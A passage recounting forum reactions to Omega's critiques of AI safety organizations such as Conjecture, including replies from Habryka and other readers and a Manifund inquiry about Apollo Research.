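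Some commenters seemed to think Omega was trying to deceive people. The non-technical author said this was far from Omega's intentions, and suspected readers would have phrased their comments differently if they had known who they were talking to. "Sometimes it feels like people don't realize that we are people too," the author wrote.

Several readers responded with sympathy, including Habryka, who wanted more such scrutiny despite disagreeing with both critiques. He thought something was off about the way Omega had approached them, but offered to comment on future drafts. He considered the discussion of Leahy's character the most important part of the Conjecture post. Another reader was glad such critiques existed but found this one too personal and felt it invaded people's privacy. This reader doubted that ordinary forum users could judge disputes between individuals.

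A member of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, asked Omega about Apollo Research, the organization Hobbhahn had co-founded, while deciding how to respond to a request from Apollo. Apollo was new and had received far less than $10 million, so it did not qualify for the series, but Manifund wanted Omega's opinion before Apollo grew into a major lab.
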